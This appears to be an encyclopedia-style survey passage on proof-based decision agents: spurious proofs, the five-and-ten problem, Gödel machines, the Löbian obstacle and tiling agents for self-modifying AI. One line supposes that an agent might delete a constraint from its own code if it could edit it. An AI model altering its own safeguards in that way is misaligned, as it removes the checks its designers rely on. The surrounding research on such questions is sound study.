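If PA is sound, step 1 never produces an action. A proof of A ≠ a would make the agent take some action that PA had proved it would not take, so PA would have proved something false. PA therefore cannot prove that the agent won't take a given action. This means PA proves at most one payoff for each action, because proving two different payoffs for the same action would rule that action out. In the five-and-ten problem, PA can prove from the world's code that taking 5 gives a payoff of 5 and taking 10 gives a payoff of 10. These are the only payoffs it proves, so the agent takes 10. The earlier derivation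 now fails at line 1, because a proof of S, combined with A = 10 → U = 10, would give a proof of A ≠ 10, and the agent would respond by taking 10.

The agent takes whatever action PA proves to be best, provided that PA proves a payoff for every action. Unlike Slepnev's first agent, it doesn't depend on an arbitrary limit on proof length, but it needs an oracle that no computer can provide and a proof system that is sound rather than merely consistent. For example, suppose the agent uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, and checks action 10 before action 5 in step 1. This system proves that every statement has a proof, so it proves that the agent finds a proof of A ≠ 10 and takes 10. The system therefore proves A ≠ 5. It is consistent if PA is, so it has no actual proof of A ≠ 10. The agent moves on to action 5, finds the proof of A ≠ 5, and takes 5.

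Step 2 fails if some action has no provable payoff. Slepnev says this often happens when the world contains players who differ from the agent. He considered the Prisoner's Dilemma easy for two identical agents with identical payoffs, but had no approach for unequal payoffs. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* identifies another assumption, in step 3, that the agent can decide which of two payoffs is larger. It can do this for whole numbers and fractions, but not for real numbers in general.

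Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfactory because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge, and because it might delete the rule if it could edit its code. The rule also doesn't carry over easily to agents that reason with probabilities. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures the number it will choose just before choosing it, and never at any other time, so a brain scan shows in advance that it will take 5. If the agent applied the rule to this evidence, it would take 10 because of the scan rather than because 10 is more than 5.

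### Doing without the oracle

Two proposals from March 2012 replace the oracle with a limited search. In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, Nesov (2012) assumes that the programmer knows a length L within which the genuine proofs can be found. If the agent also found a spurious proof of length at most L, combining it with the genuine one would give a proof, only slightly longer than 2L, that the agent does not take some action a. The agent therefore only needs to search for proofs of A ≠ a up to that length and take action a if it finds one. A commenter pointed out that the length limit is part of the agent's code, so raising it could also lengthen the proofs about the agent. Nesov agreed and replied that L must be chosen so that it still works with the higher limit.

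In *A model of UDT without proof limits*, Slepnev (2012) lets the agent determine the limit on proof length itself. The agent searches until it has proved a conditional for every action. It then looks for proofs shorter than 10ᴸ that A ≠ a, where L is the length of the longest proof of a conditional. If it finds one, it takes action a. Otherwise it takes the best action according to the conditionals.

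Suppose the agent's first search produced a spurious proof that taking 10 yields 0. The proof has to state what it proves, so L is probably larger than the length of the world program. In simple problems, 10ᴸ is then easily long enough for the genuine proof that taking 10 yields 10, and for the proof of A ≠ 10 that follows from the two. The agent would find the proof of A ≠ 10 and then take 10, so its system would have proved a false statement. This can't happen if the system is sound, so the first search doesn't produce the spurious proof.

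A computer could in principle run this agent, though if L is 200, the second search covers proofs of up to 10²⁰⁰ symbols. The agent fails on any problem where a spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the genuine one. Slepnev expected that someone could construct such a problem but had not found one. His argument also depends on how the world program is written, so it can fail for another program that returns the same number.

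### Trying the best outcome first

Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that needs no separate rule against predictions. It receives a list of possible outcomes, ordered from best to worst. For each outcome, it asks an oracle about each action in turn, checking whether Peano arithmetic proves that the action leads to that outcome. It takes the first action for which the answer is yes.

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent first looks for an action that leads to the outcome 10. PA proves that taking 10 does, so the agent takes 10 unless PA also proves that taking 5 leads to 10 and the agent checks 5 first. PA could prove this about 5 only if it also proved A ≠ 5. The agent would then take 5, making A ≠ 5 false, so this cannot happen if PA is sound.

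In general, if PA proved that the agent does not take some action, it would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome, so the agent would stop at that outcome. The agent cannot take the action that PA has ruled out, so it must take another one that provably leads to the best outcome, and it actually gets that outcome. If PA rules out no action, all the conditionals it proves are genuine.

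This protection works only when the agent reasons about itself. Suppose someone uses the same procedure to advise a program that always chooses Low, in a world where High, Medium and Low lead to outcomes of 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that this program doesn't choose Medium, and therefore that if it chooses Medium, the outcome is 3. If the procedure checks Medium before High, it recommends Medium. The argument in the previous paragraph requires the proofs to be about the program that runs the search, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists.

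Benson-Tilsen proved that an agent's choice can depend on the order in which it searches for proofs. In his model, the agent has an oracle and knows its own search order, and it tries possible payoffs for each action until one is provable. For every action it ends up with either the true payoff or the first payoff on its list. If it tries 5 first for taking 5 and 0 first for taking 10, it takes 5. If it tries 10 first for both actions, it takes 10. The agent is guaranteed the best result in every problem with the same actions and possible payoffs if and only if it tries the highest possible payoff first for every action. This has the same effect as playing chicken, because if PA proves that the agent won't take an action, that action immediately gets the highest payoff. The theorem covers only this type of agent, so other types may not need such a rule.

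Researchers later rewrote the ordered search in provability logic, the logic of □. A computer can decide every statement in this logic, so it can run the agent without an oracle. The world must then also be described by a formula of this logic, which is possible for Newcomb's problem but not for realistic physics.

### Short proofs, normalised proofs and random choices

Another approach is to tell spurious proofs from genuine ones by their form. A commenter on Slepnev's oracle post suggested rejecting a conditional P → Q if the shortest way to prove it is to prove that P is false or that Q is true. Slepnev replied that the problem can be brought back by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Any argument that the agent chooses well would then depend on the exact order in which it searches proofs. His example with the long calculation also casts doubt on this approach,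 because the spurious proof there can be shorter than the genuine one.

A related hypothesis is that an agent should trust conditionals with short normalised proofs. A normalised proof contains no detours, such as proving a general lemma and then applying it to a single case. Löb's theorem relies on rule 2 for □, which can fail for normalised proofs because combining two of them may create a detour. The derivation of S above therefore fails, but this doesn't prove that the remaining conditionals are the right ones. Tracing an agent's run step by step can also prove that it doesn't take 10, so the agent still needs a limit on proof length. A genuine normalised proof about a large world may exceed that limit.

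Agents that reason with probabilities have the same problem. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers agents that rely on a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements through a simulated betting market. A trader in this market can bet that an action would turn out badly. If the agent believes this and avoids the action, the bet never takes effect, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet in the next round.

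One attempted fix is for the agent to sometimes choose at random. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that does this 1% of the time takes 10 at least 0.5% of the time, so the payoff for taking 10 is well defined. Newcomb's problem is harder. Suppose the agent normally takes both boxes and the predictor runs a copy that makes its own independent random choices. The copy takes one box only 0.5% of the time, whatever the agent does, so taking one box averages $5,000 and taking both averages $6,000. The agent therefore keeps taking both and usually gets $1,000. Slepnev objected that a similar proposal would require the copies to make the same random choices, which he considered unrealistic in problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

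### Leaving one's own decision out

Some philosophers would say the agent should never have tried to predict itself. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, compares certain paradoxes of choice to the logical paradoxes, which Bertrand Russell and others blocked by forbidding certain kinds of circularity. Gaifman proposes a similar principle for choices, which limits how an agent may predict what it will choose. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that an agent shouldn't even assign probabilities to its options while deliberating.

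An exchange in the comments on Slepnev's 2010 post supports this view. One commenter proposed giving the agent an axiom that it maximises its payoff, meaning that if one action implies a higher payoff than another, the agent does not take the other. A second participant derived a contradiction from this. In Newcomb's problem, the axiom implies that the agent doesn't take both boxes. The statement "if the agent takes both boxes, it gets a billion" is then vacuously true, so by the same axiom the agent doesn't take just one box either. The second participant concluded that the agent should not know its decision while it works out what depends on that decision, and that this is hardly a handicap, because the decision depends on the result.

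The simplest way to follow this advice is to treat the action as an unknown input x and work out the payoff for each value. Several commenters proposed this, and it works in the five-and-ten problem. Slepnev replied that there are many ways to rewrite a world program as a function of x. If the world contains the agent and a slightly altered copy, the rewriting may replace one and miss the other, and the agent would then defect against a program equivalent to itself. Benson-Tilsen mentions a variant in which the agent proves what would happen to any program that took a given action in its place. This gives the right payoffs if the world responds only to actions, but he wanted to study agents that can recognise their own copies by logical deduction.

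The philosopher Schwarz questions the assumption that creates the difficulty, which is that the agent must suppose something mathematically false. In functional decision theory, a relative of UDT, the agent supposes that a mathematical function has a different output from its real one. Schwarz sees no obvious reason to require this. The agent could instead suppose that the machine runs a different program, which is possible. But one would then have to specify which other machines also run a different program, and this again raises the question of what counts as a copy.

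An agent that ignores its own code cannot find out that `agent2()` will return the same number it does, but an agent that uses all the information in its code may find out which number that is. In a 2012 post, Nesov aims for a middle ground, where the agent can prove what follows from each possible action but cannot prove which action it will take.

Too much knowledge about other programs can cause a similar failure. In a version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor", the agent has far more computing power than the predictor, so it can run the predictor and see whether the second box is full. Either way, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, so the agent takes both. The predictor expects this and leaves the second box empty. Wei Dai describes the same problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma in a 2011 text that he later published in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. While the more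 powerful of two UDT agents works out the consequences of its options, it is likely to simulate the other agent and prove what it does, so that the other agent's move looks fixed.

Nesov suggested playing chicken with the predictor as well. The predictor fills the second box only if it can prove that the agent takes just that box. The agent takes both boxes if it proves, within a limited number of steps, that the second box is full. The agent then cannot find such a proof within that limit, which may make it simple enough for the predictor to reason about. Nesov left open the problem of proving that the agent would then take only the second box and find it full. Wei Dai asked how an agent would know which parts of the world to make unpredictable in this way. Nesov replied that it might be best to do so for every fact that remains predictable once the agent assumes a particular decision, but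 he had no complete procedure.

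## Trusting one's own proofs when rewriting oneself

The agents in the previous section use proofs to choose a single action. An agent that can also edit its own code can turn itself into a different program, and the value of doing so depends on what the new program will do. The natural successor to an agent that acts on proofs is a better agent that also acts on proofs. To approve this successor, the first agent has to prove that acting on such proofs turns out well, and Löb's theorem makes this difficult.

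### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a computer that may rewrite any part of its software once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Its initial software has two parts. A problem solver, which need not be very good, deals with the environment, for example by steering a robot. Meanwhile, a proof searcher looks for replacement programs and proofs that they would be improvements.

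The proofs start from axioms stored in the machine. The axioms specify how each hardware instruction changes the memory, how the environment may behave, which results count as rewards or costs, and what the initial software is. The axioms about the software are themselves part of the software. Schmidhuber sees no fundamental problem with this apparent circularity, since software can include a program that prints that same software, as a quine does.

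Schmidhuber's machine can also read part of its memory and add what it finds to a proof as a theorem. This is useful because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to determine its output. But some parts of the memory, such as the pointer to the current instruction, change while the machine is reading them, so it first checks whether the part it is about to read will stay the same. Von Neumann had his machine copy a description instead of a working machine for a similar reason.

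A single bit determines whether the machine hands control to the replacement program. Let u(1) be the expected utility if the machine sets this bit to 1, and u(0) the expected utility if it leaves the bit at 0. The machine sets the bit only after proving what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

> u(1) > u(0)

If the bit stays at 0, the proof searcher continues and may find a better replacement later, so u(0) already includes the value of waiting. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem follows almost immediately. If the axioms are consistent and the machine proves a target theorem, then switching now has higher utility than waiting for another replacement. "Optimal" here is relative to the axioms, the utility function and what the current proof searcher would find.

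This theorem requires the system to be sound, at least about target theorems, and not just consistent, because a consistent system with a false axiom can prove a false target theorem. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine ever finds a proof. Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove, and argues that humans could not do much about such improvements either.

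He suggests that some target theorems may be easy to prove, such as one showing that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth a moment's work. But a faster searcher finds and acts on more proofs in the same time, which is an improvement only if the theorems it proves are true.

### Checking a proof before acting

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, examine this problem with a simpler agent. The agent makes an observation o and chooses an action. It has a fallback policy, which assigns a default action f(o) to every observation. The default might be to do nothing, which is at least unlikely to cause a disaster. The agent also has a suggester, a clever program that its designer does not fully trust. The suggester may propose an action a together with a proof, in some formal theory T, that

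> EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o))

EU stands for expected utility. The agent checks the proof, takes action a if the proof is valid, and otherwise takes f(o). It never has to calculate an expected utility, because the proofs only need a definition of EU. The theory T might be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are much stronger than PA.

The designer can argue that this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy. If the agent takes the default action, it does equally well. If it takes another action, T proves that this action is at least as good, and the designer believes what T proves.

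Now suppose that one action would turn the agent into a successor of the same design, with its own suggester, fallback policy and theory T′. The agent can approve this action if T proves three things:

1. The action works as intended, so its expected utility is the average of what the successor achieves over all its possible observations. (An extra term covers the possibility that something interferes with the successor's workings.)
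2. If the successor always took its own default action, the result would be at least as good as the present default.
3. Whatever the successor observes, its action is at least as good as its own default.

Fallenstein and Soares assume that T proves the first two, which are about the environment. The third is what the designer argued about the original agent, and T can start the same argument by examining the successor's code. Either the successor takes its default action, or T′ proves that its action is at least as good. To conclude that the action really is at least as good, T must prove, for every statement φ about numbers and every number n,

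> □φ(n) → φ(n)

Here □ stands for provability in T′, the successor's theory. The condition covers the comparison of actions because there are finitely many observations and actions, so numbers can encode them. If T proves the condition, it also proves point 3, and the agent can approve its successor.

### A theory that declares itself reliable

The agent would normally keep its theory when it rewrites itself, so that T′ = T. The condition then requires T to prove that its own theorems are true. One can write down such a theory by adding to ZFC, for every φ, the axiom "for every n, if this theory proves φ(n), then φ(n)". The diagonal lemma allows "this theory" to refer to a list of axioms that includes the axiom containing those words.

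But the theory is inconsistent. If φ(n) is 0 = 1, the axiom asserts the theory's own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent theory can prove. Löb's theorem leads to absurd conclusions more directly, because a theory that proves □φ(n) → φ(n) for every φ also proves every φ(n). One such φ(n) states that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's default, so the agent would have a proof that the new fallback policy is the worst of all policies.

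If T and T′ are both ZFC, which mathematicians generally believe to be consistent, the argument for point 3 still fails because ZFC does not prove the condition. The agent therefore cannot use the argument to approve even an obviously harmless rewrite. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this problem the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper. The post announcing the paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, the obstacle applies even to an agent that leaves its code unchanged, because this counts as rewriting itself into an identical agent.

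They argue that a Gödel machine has the same problem, since it cannot establish that another Gödel machine with the same axioms is reliable. It also has trouble showing that any change is better than staying as it is. The machine cannot prove its axioms consistent, and if they were inconsistent, the unmodified machine could find a proof in favour of any policy and might by luck adopt the best one. No change could improve on that, so the machine cannot prove u(1) > u(0), meaning that changing is better than not changing. Schmidhuber also offers a version with ≥ in place of >, but this hardly helps, because only another optimal policy is as good as an optimal one.

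This objection defeats the general argument that a Gödel machine could approve improved versions of itself. It doesn't rule out every rewrite, since Schmidhuber points out that one can devise simple tasks and axioms for which a target theorem has a short proof.

### The procrastination paradox

The Löbian obstacle also protects the agent from a bad argument. Suppose an agent's only goal is that someone presses a certain button, and it doesn't matter when. At each step the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same code. Its default action is to press. An agent that trusts its own proofs can reason as follows:

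1. Suppose I do nothing now.
2. At the next step, I will either press the button or do nothing again.
3. If I press it, my goal is achieved.
4. If I do nothing again, it will be because I have proved that the button still gets pressed eventually.
5. What I prove is true, so in that case too the button gets pressed.
6. The button gets pressed either way, so I can do nothing now.

The agent does nothing. Every later step is identical, so nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

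The mistake is in line 5. Each proof relies on a later proof, and none relies on anyone pressing the button. In the formal version, pressing has utility 1, and doing nothing has the same utility as whatever the agent does next. If the agent also does nothing next time, the utility of doing nothing only has to equal itself, which is true of any number, including 1.

Line 5 is an instance of □φ(n) → φ(n) for the agent's own theory. An agent that uses ZFC cannot take this step, so it doesn't find the proof. It takes the default action and presses the button. The obstacle blocks this bad argument just as it blocks good arguments for harmless rewrites. A solution that simply restored self-trust would bring the paradox back.

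The informal argument requires only that the agent trust its later reasoning enough, so it doesn't depend on formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares report that versions of the paradox have affected two attempts to avoid the obstacle, one of which used probabilities instead of proofs.

*Naturalistic trust among AIs* illustrates the problem with a mathematician who proves a theorem by relying on the fact that her advisor proved it. Her advisor relied on her own advisor, and so on, so infinitely many people have a proof but nobody has worked it out directly. The post explains that Löb's theorem rules this out in a sound system such as PA. Each advisor would have to use a weaker system than her student, so the proofs could not all rest on the same trust.

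### Seven rewrites

The simplest way around the obstacle is to let each successor use a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same kind of axioms about T₁, and continue up to T₇. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ proves the condition that the argument for point 3 requires. That successor can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and cannot justify another rewrite in this way.

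These theories are consistent if ZFC plus the existence of a certain very large infinite set is consistent, which set theorists often assume. Seven is only an example, and a designer could start with T₁₀₀₀. But the supply of theories is still finite, and in this model the agent uses up one at every step even if it changes nothing else.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found an endless sequence of theories in which each one proves that everything the next one proves is true. An agent could move along this sequence forever. The theories are consistent but unsound, and the button example shows why. Suppose the agent at each step presses the button unless its current theory proves that a later agent will press it. The current theory can prove that the next agent will either press the button or have a proof that a later one will. Since it also proves that whatever the next theory proves is true, it proves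 that a later agent will press the button, and the present agent does nothing. The same happens at every step, so nobody presses the button and all these theorems are false.

### A chain that does not run out

Fallenstein and Paul Christiano found an endless sequence of sound theories at a workshop in December 2013 by asking for less trust. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, defines theories V₀, V₁, V₂ and so on. Each theory Vₙ is PA with one extra axiom:

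> If n does not encode a ZFC proof of a contradiction, then Vₙ₊₁ is consistent.

For any particular n, PA can decide whether n encodes such a proof. Assuming ZFC is consistent, n does not encode one, so Vₙ proves that Vₙ₊₁ is consistent. The condition in the axiom prevents PA from proving that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent. If PA could prove that, an argument like Löb's would show that V₀ is inconsistent.

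Each theory's definition refers to the next, so no theory in the sequence can be defined first. *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* (Stiennon, 2013) presents a result, mainly by Will Sawin, that exactly one sequence of theories fits a circular definition of this kind.

The proof that V₀ is consistent has two stages. The first shows that ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, V₀ is consistent. Working inside ZFC, suppose that ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that encodes a ZFC proof of a contradiction. The condition in Vₙ's axiom is then false, so Vₙ proves no more than PA. Vₙ₋₁ adds to PA only the claim that PA is consistent, Vₙ₋₂ adds only the claim that this slightly stronger theory is consistent, and so on down to V₀. ZFC proves that all of these theories are consistent, including V₀.

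Second, suppose V₀ were inconsistent. ZFC could verify this and would therefore prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem ZFC would be inconsistent. Hence V₀ is consistent if ZFC is. The later theories are then consistent too, because if Vₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Vₙ could prove both that Vₙ₊₁ is inconsistent and that it is consistent.

Proving a successor's theory consistent is enough to trust it about statements of the form "for every t, ψ(t)", where a program can check ψ(t) for each t. Suppose Vₙ₊₁ proves such a statement but the statement is false. Then ψ(t) fails for some t, and Vₙ₊₁ can check that case and disprove the statement, which makes Vₙ₊₁ inconsistent. But Vₙ proves that Vₙ₊₁ is consistent, so Vₙ can conclude that the statement is true.

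Fallenstein's example is the goal "do not destroy the world". If a program can simulate the world, it can check for each time t whether the world still exists at t. An agent with this goal can approve a successor, which can approve another, without end. No single moment can disprove the claim that somebody will eventually press the button, so this argument gives the agent no reason to trust a successor's proof of that claim, and the procrastination argument fails.

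Many goals can't be stated as "this never happens". Fallenstein and Soares therefore adapt the method to agents that add up rewards over time, giving later rewards less weight so that the total is finite. To compare an action with the default, the agent takes the action's weighted rewards up to one time and adds the most that all later rewards could contribute. If this sum is at least as large as the default's weighted rewards up to a second time, for every pair of times, then the action's total is at least as large as the default's. A program can check each pair if the rewards, the weights and the sum of all the weights are computable fractions. The comparison can therefore be stated in the form the method needs, as "no pair ever fails the check".

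The successors' theories still get weaker. Vₙ proves everything that Vₙ₊₁ proves and also that Vₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Vₙ₊₁ cannot prove. But the loss is small. Fallenstein shows that from some point on, all the theories have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength.

The method cannot be extended very far beyond consistency. A stronger property, 2-consistency, requires a theory to be reliable about more complicated statements. No program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next 2-consistent. In *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, Łełyk and Walsh (2025) ask whether such sequences exist if no program has to be able to list them, and find that the answer depends partly on how one encodes the sequence in arithmetic.

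### Proving that a proof will exist

In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) keeps a single theory and changes the standard that a successor must meet. In his example, adapted from Slepnev, a program is either offered some chocolate or given the source code of a program Y and asked whether to accept Y as a successor. The program and every later program in the chain should accept the chocolate.

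A program is good if every program accepts the chocolate in any finite chain that starts with it and where each program accepts the next. The obvious design accepts the chocolate, and accepts Y if PA proves that Y is good. This program is good if PA is sound, but it cannot accept a copy of itself. To do so, it would need a proof that, for every Y, if PA proves Y is good, then Y is good. When Y refuses the chocolate, PA can prove that Y isn't good, so proving this conditional for such a Y would also prove that PA is consistent.

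Payor's new standard, here written good*, has two parts:

- X accepts the chocolate.
- For every Y that X accepts as its successor, PA proves good*(Y).

This definition refers to itself only inside a claim about provability, so quining can construct it. The new program accepts the chocolate, and accepts Y if PA proves good*(Y). To show that the program is good*, PA has to prove □good*(Y) → □good*(Y) for every Y, which is trivial. The program therefore accepts a copy of itself.

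A programmer who believes that PA is sound can follow any chain of successors. The first program accepts the chocolate, and PA proves that the next one is good*. Since PA is sound, that program really is good*, so it accepts the chocolate too, and the same argument applies to each later successor. The program cannot make this argument in general, and can only prove that each successor it accepts will come with a proof.

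The new program accepts the old program and every successor that the old one would accept. It rejects a program that accepts Y based on a proof that good*(Y) is provable, because PA cannot prove in general that □□good*(Y) implies □good*(Y). Payor calls the method brittle and says that someone proposed the idea at least 13 years earlier. A commenter worried that the definition of good* might have several solutions, so that programs using different ones would reject each other, but withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem implies that all the solutions are provably equivalent.

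The method suits goals that every program in the chain must meet, but it can fail for goals that only one of them must meet. Suppose we replace the chocolate with the button, and call a program good* if it presses the button or hands over to a successor that is provably good*. A program that always hands over to a copy of itself is then good* if and only if PA proves that it is. This makes "the program is good*" a Henkin sentence, so PA proves it. The program is therefore good*, although neither it nor any of its copies ever presses the button.

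### Giving up a rule

Löb's theorem depends on three rules about □, so another option is to drop one of them. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) applies this idea to the logics that philosophers and game theorists use to model knowledge and belief. If □X means "the agent knows X", rule 3 means that an agent who knows something also knows that it knows it. The usual logics of knowledge contain all three rules and the principle that whatever an agent knows is true. If the agent can also consider self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem implies that it knows every sentence, including false ones. The usual logic of belief assumes only that the agent never believes a contradiction, not that its beliefs are true, but it fails in the same way.

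Ahrenbach proposes two logics without rule 3, which he calls Löb-safe. In the stronger one, an agent believes X only if its beliefs don't rule out that it knows X. In the weaker one, an agent believes X only if its knowledge doesn't rule this out. The drawback is that agents may know something without knowing that they know it. This is plausible for people but odd for a program that acts on proofs. Checking a written proof is routine, which is why rule 3 holds for PA.

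Dropping rule 3 also does not protect the logic of knowledge from paradox. Montague's paradox, here about the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence", needs only rule 1 and the principle that whatever is known is true. Ahrenbach keeps both. His logics block Löb's theorem, but they can be consistent only if they exclude this sentence, and he wanted them to cover agents that can reason about such sentences. The paradox does not arise in this way for belief, because beliefs may be false.

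### Agents that reason with probabilities

Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport build on this to study agents that maximise expected utility. They say an agent's properties tile if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. Like Slepnev's agent, theirs follow versions of updateless decision theory (UDT). The definition of such an agent's policy refers to the policy itself, and they note that quines resolve this circularity.

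One version, UDT 1.1, chooses its whole policy at once. If rewards depend only on the agent's outward behaviour, then for every policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues consider this result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision and so has no later decision to trust. They want an agent to trust later choices that it cannot yet predict, as any agent must if its successor will do new thinking.

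The earlier version, UDT 1.0, chooses each action separately, which can lead to poor coordination. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, knows which try it is on, and has no memory of its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects to press red on the other try, it presses red on this one. An agent like this has a reason to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues therefore assume that such problems don't arise, and that a self-modifying action changes only one of the agent's other responses. Their proof then has four steps:

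1. Modifying a later response is worth as much as pretending to do so when the agent would respond that way anyway.
2. This is worth at most as much as the best combination of an ordinary action now and any later response.
3. The agent expects its own later choice to do at least as well as the response in that combination.
4. So some ordinary action now is at least as good as the self-modification.

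Step 3 serves the same purpose as □φ(n) → φ(n) did for agents that rely on proofs. The agent need not know which action it will choose later, but it must not underestimate how good that action will be. Demski and colleagues compare this requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and count it among the proof's weaknesses. They present their results as sketches. The conclusion is also too weak for a Gödel machine, since it leaves the agent with no reason to change itself but does not help it recognise an improvement.

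Demski has since turned to logical inductors, whose probabilities for mathematical statements change as they compute longer. The page *Abram Demski* from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a 2026 project with two logical inductors. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents progress in AI. The aim is to find out when one should trust the other. The 2026 post *what comes with cheap math* expresses the hope that this will help to model when repeated self-improvement goes well or badly.

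Logical inductors come to trust their own later judgements. As Payor explains in the comments on his post, if such an inductor learns that its future self will assign probability p to a statement, its probability for that statement approaches p over time. But this guarantee holds only in the limit and allows any finite number of mistakes before then, and a single mistake could ruin an agent's attempt to rewrite itself.

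## What source code does not tell a program about itself

In the cases so far, an agent that needed its own source code could always get it, either by quining or because the rules of its game provided it. But an agent also has a memory that changes as it runs, a machine that runs it, and a future, and people disagree about how much of this it can describe.

### Can an agent describe itself completely?

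In a LessWrong discussion about how an artificial agent might relate its observations to the physical world, one side argued that no agent can represent itself in full, because it would have to represent itself representing itself, and so on without end. The other side called this obviously false, since quining lets a program contain an exact description of itself. An objection to this was that a quine yields only text, not the contents of registers and main memory or the voltages in the circuits. For example, when a neural network makes a mistake, the code that defines its artificial neurons may not explain it, because what the network has learned is in memory. The reply was that a program without inputs can recompute its past states by simulating itself from the start.

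In *Embedded World-Models*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant write that "an agent can't fit inside its own head", because a model of the world in every detail would include a model of the agent as big as the agent. But they allow that an agent smaller than the world might know the world's exact laws and starting state but still be unable to work out most of what follows.

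A program cannot store a full listing of its machine's memory, because listing N bits takes N bits and would leave no room for the program. But it can store a shorter, complete description if it starts with empty memory and receives no input, because its text and the number of steps so far then determine its state. If the text takes 10,000 bits, then after a billion steps the description needs only another 30 bits for the step number, even if the program has filled a hundred million bits of memory. The program can get its text by quining and keep count of its steps.

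Reconstructing a state from this description takes time. Suppose, as before, that building the text takes 1,000 steps and simulating one step takes 10. If the program starts to reconstruct its current state after a million steps, it finishes at step 11,001,000, when that state is about ten million steps old. The program also needs enough free memory to hold the simulated memory. Reading memory directly is faster, but the contents may change during the reading, so Schmidhuber's Gödel machine checks for this first.

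A program's source code does not record the inputs the program has received. A program that has received a thousand random bits could have any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ histories, and its source code is the same in all of them. It can reconstruct its past only if it kept a record of the bits, and no compression method shortens such records on average. If it erased the bits, no amount of computation can recover them. The source code also does not specify the voltages in the hardware, since the same program can run on many kinds of hardware.

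Quining therefore refutes the argument from endless regress, at least for programs that take no input or have recorded all the input they received. It doesn't give a program a full, up-to-date description of its own memory.

### Knowing the text but not what it will do

If a program takes no input, its text also determines everything it will do, but running it may be the quickest way to find out what that is. Consider a program that obtains its own text, applies a cryptographic hash function to it a billion times, feeding each result into the next step, and prints the first bit of the final result. A hash function scrambles a text into a string of fixed length, and cryptographers design such functions to have no shortcuts. The text determines the printed bit, but the program cannot predict it better than chance until it has nearly finished running. By Rice's theorem, no general method of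 analysis can predict the behavior of all programs from their text.

Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of ignorance logical uncertainty, because it concerns the consequences of one's beliefs. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for it, since the theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything its beliefs imply. An observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, so an agent that hasn't worked out what its hypotheses predict, including its hypotheses about itself, can't tell which one the observation favours.

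One remedy is to assign probabilities to mathematical statements and adjust them after each new proof, but MIRI explains that the probabilities may then swing back and forth forever. Logical inductors, the betting-market algorithms from the previous sections, have to withstand only those betting strategies that a computer can work out quickly.

### Which object is running the program?

Suppose two computers in different rooms run the same program without inputs. Each run can obtain the program's text, and both runs produce the same output. If the program prints "I am in the left-hand room", that statement is false in the other room. The program cannot determine which room it is in by analyzing its text, because the text is the same in both.

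A camera would make the two runs differ, but the agent would still need a rule, which researchers call a bridge hypothesis, that connects camera images with objects. For example, an agent might observe a sequence of colours and suppose that they come from neighbouring tiles on a grid. It could assume complicated laws for the tiles and a simple match between tiles and colours, or simple laws and a complicated match. Both theories can fit everything it has seen and still predict different colours next. The agent can't determine which is right from its source code alone, because the answer depends on how its sensors are connected to the world.

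Naturalized induction is the problem of learning a model of the world that includes oneself. Hutter's agent AIXI doesn't face this problem because it treats the world as something outside itself with which it exchanges signals, so it has no natural way to represent the possibility of an anvil falling on its computer and ending its calculations. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent with three separate parts: knowledge of itself from introspection, hypotheses about the universe, and a bridge between the two. They aren't sure this is the right structure, and they doubt that babies learn this way.

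An updateless agent doesn't have to decide which of several copies it is, because its policy applies to all of them. But to prove what a policy would lead to in a given world program, it still has to find the processes in that world that carry out its own program, which might be currents in certain transistors.

The agent still needs a standard for what counts as carrying out its program. With a sufficiently contrived way of translating physical states into steps of a computation, even a rock could qualify, so the agent has to prefer simple translations. The AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) covers a later approach to naturalized induction by Kosoy and Alexander Appel.

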